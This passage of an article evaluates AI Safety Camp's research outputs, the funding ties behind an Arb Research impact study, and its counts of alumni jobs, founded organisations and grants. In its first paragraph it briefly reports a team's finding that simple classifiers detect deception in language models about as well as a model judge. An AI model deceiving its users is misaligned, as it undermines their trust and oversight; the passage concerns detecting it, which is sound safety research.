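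Kwa had also noticed that most of the papers the camp listed dated from 2021 or before. Newer editions have continued to produce research. According to AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, one team in edition 10 found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation in several of its layers, while another model, Gemma, does not. The team submitted its paper to AAAI, a large AI conference. Another team found that simple classifiers detect deception in language models about as well as a second model acting as the judge, and submitted the work to a workshop after about six weeks.

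These examples are evidence against a sharp fall in output, but a submitted paper may not be accepted, and the list doesn't show how much other researchers value the work. Counting papers also favours technical projects. One team in the same edition handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, which might have done good or harm but would not have produced a paper.

### The camp paid for the study

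The organisers paid Arb $10,000, about a sixth of the lean budget. Arb's directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, are both alumni of the camp. Leech left the investigation to Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but both directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Arb named Leech as a typical example of the researchers who said in the survey that the camp had been pivotal for them.

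One person in the January 2024 discussion thought evaluators very rarely criticise their clients strongly in public. Linsefors replied that Arb was unlikely to get more work from the camp whatever it found. The critic answered that people still feel indebted to whoever has paid them. Ellen largely agreed, and advised readers to read the report with some scepticism.

Bias could most easily have affected Arb's judgements about individuals, such as which of the 21 new authors the camp had influenced. Arb published the numbers for each step, so sceptical readers can apply a lower rate.

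Some evidence that the camp did not pay for is also favourable. The organisers reported that the camp ranked first for average usefulness in a survey by Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher. The researcher who interviewed participants found them quite positive too. Neither source shows how many people entered the field because of the camp, but both make it less likely that Arb told its client what it wanted to hear.

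### What the camp counts as its results

AI Safety Camp reported in its appeal for edition 11 that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and that projects from the camp had later received $1.4 million in grants. Some of this would have happened without the camp.

The total of 43 jobs probably includes most of the founders on the organisers' own list. That list has 29 jobs, one contract and at least 16 founders, with interns and visiting scholars listed separately. The total may also include a job at OpenAI, although the organisers consider positions there harmful overall. But it could be too low, because the organisers list only the positions they know about and have missed some before.

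Alumni helped found ten organisations on the list. The organisers say only three of these, Arb Research, AI Safety Support and the AI Standards Lab, grew out of conversations at the camp. The other seven, including Apollo, are weaker evidence of what the camp achieved.

About 65% of the grant money went to two projects, Ellen's own and the one that became the AI Standards Lab. Grantmakers paid the $1.4 million for further work, and its benefit depends on what the projects did with it, so it is not a return on the money spent on the camp.

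MATS's results need the same caution. It says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and around 10% have co-founded organisations, but many of its applicants are already skilled, and it accepts only a minority. Its alumni would probably have done better than the camp's even if neither program had taught its participants anything.
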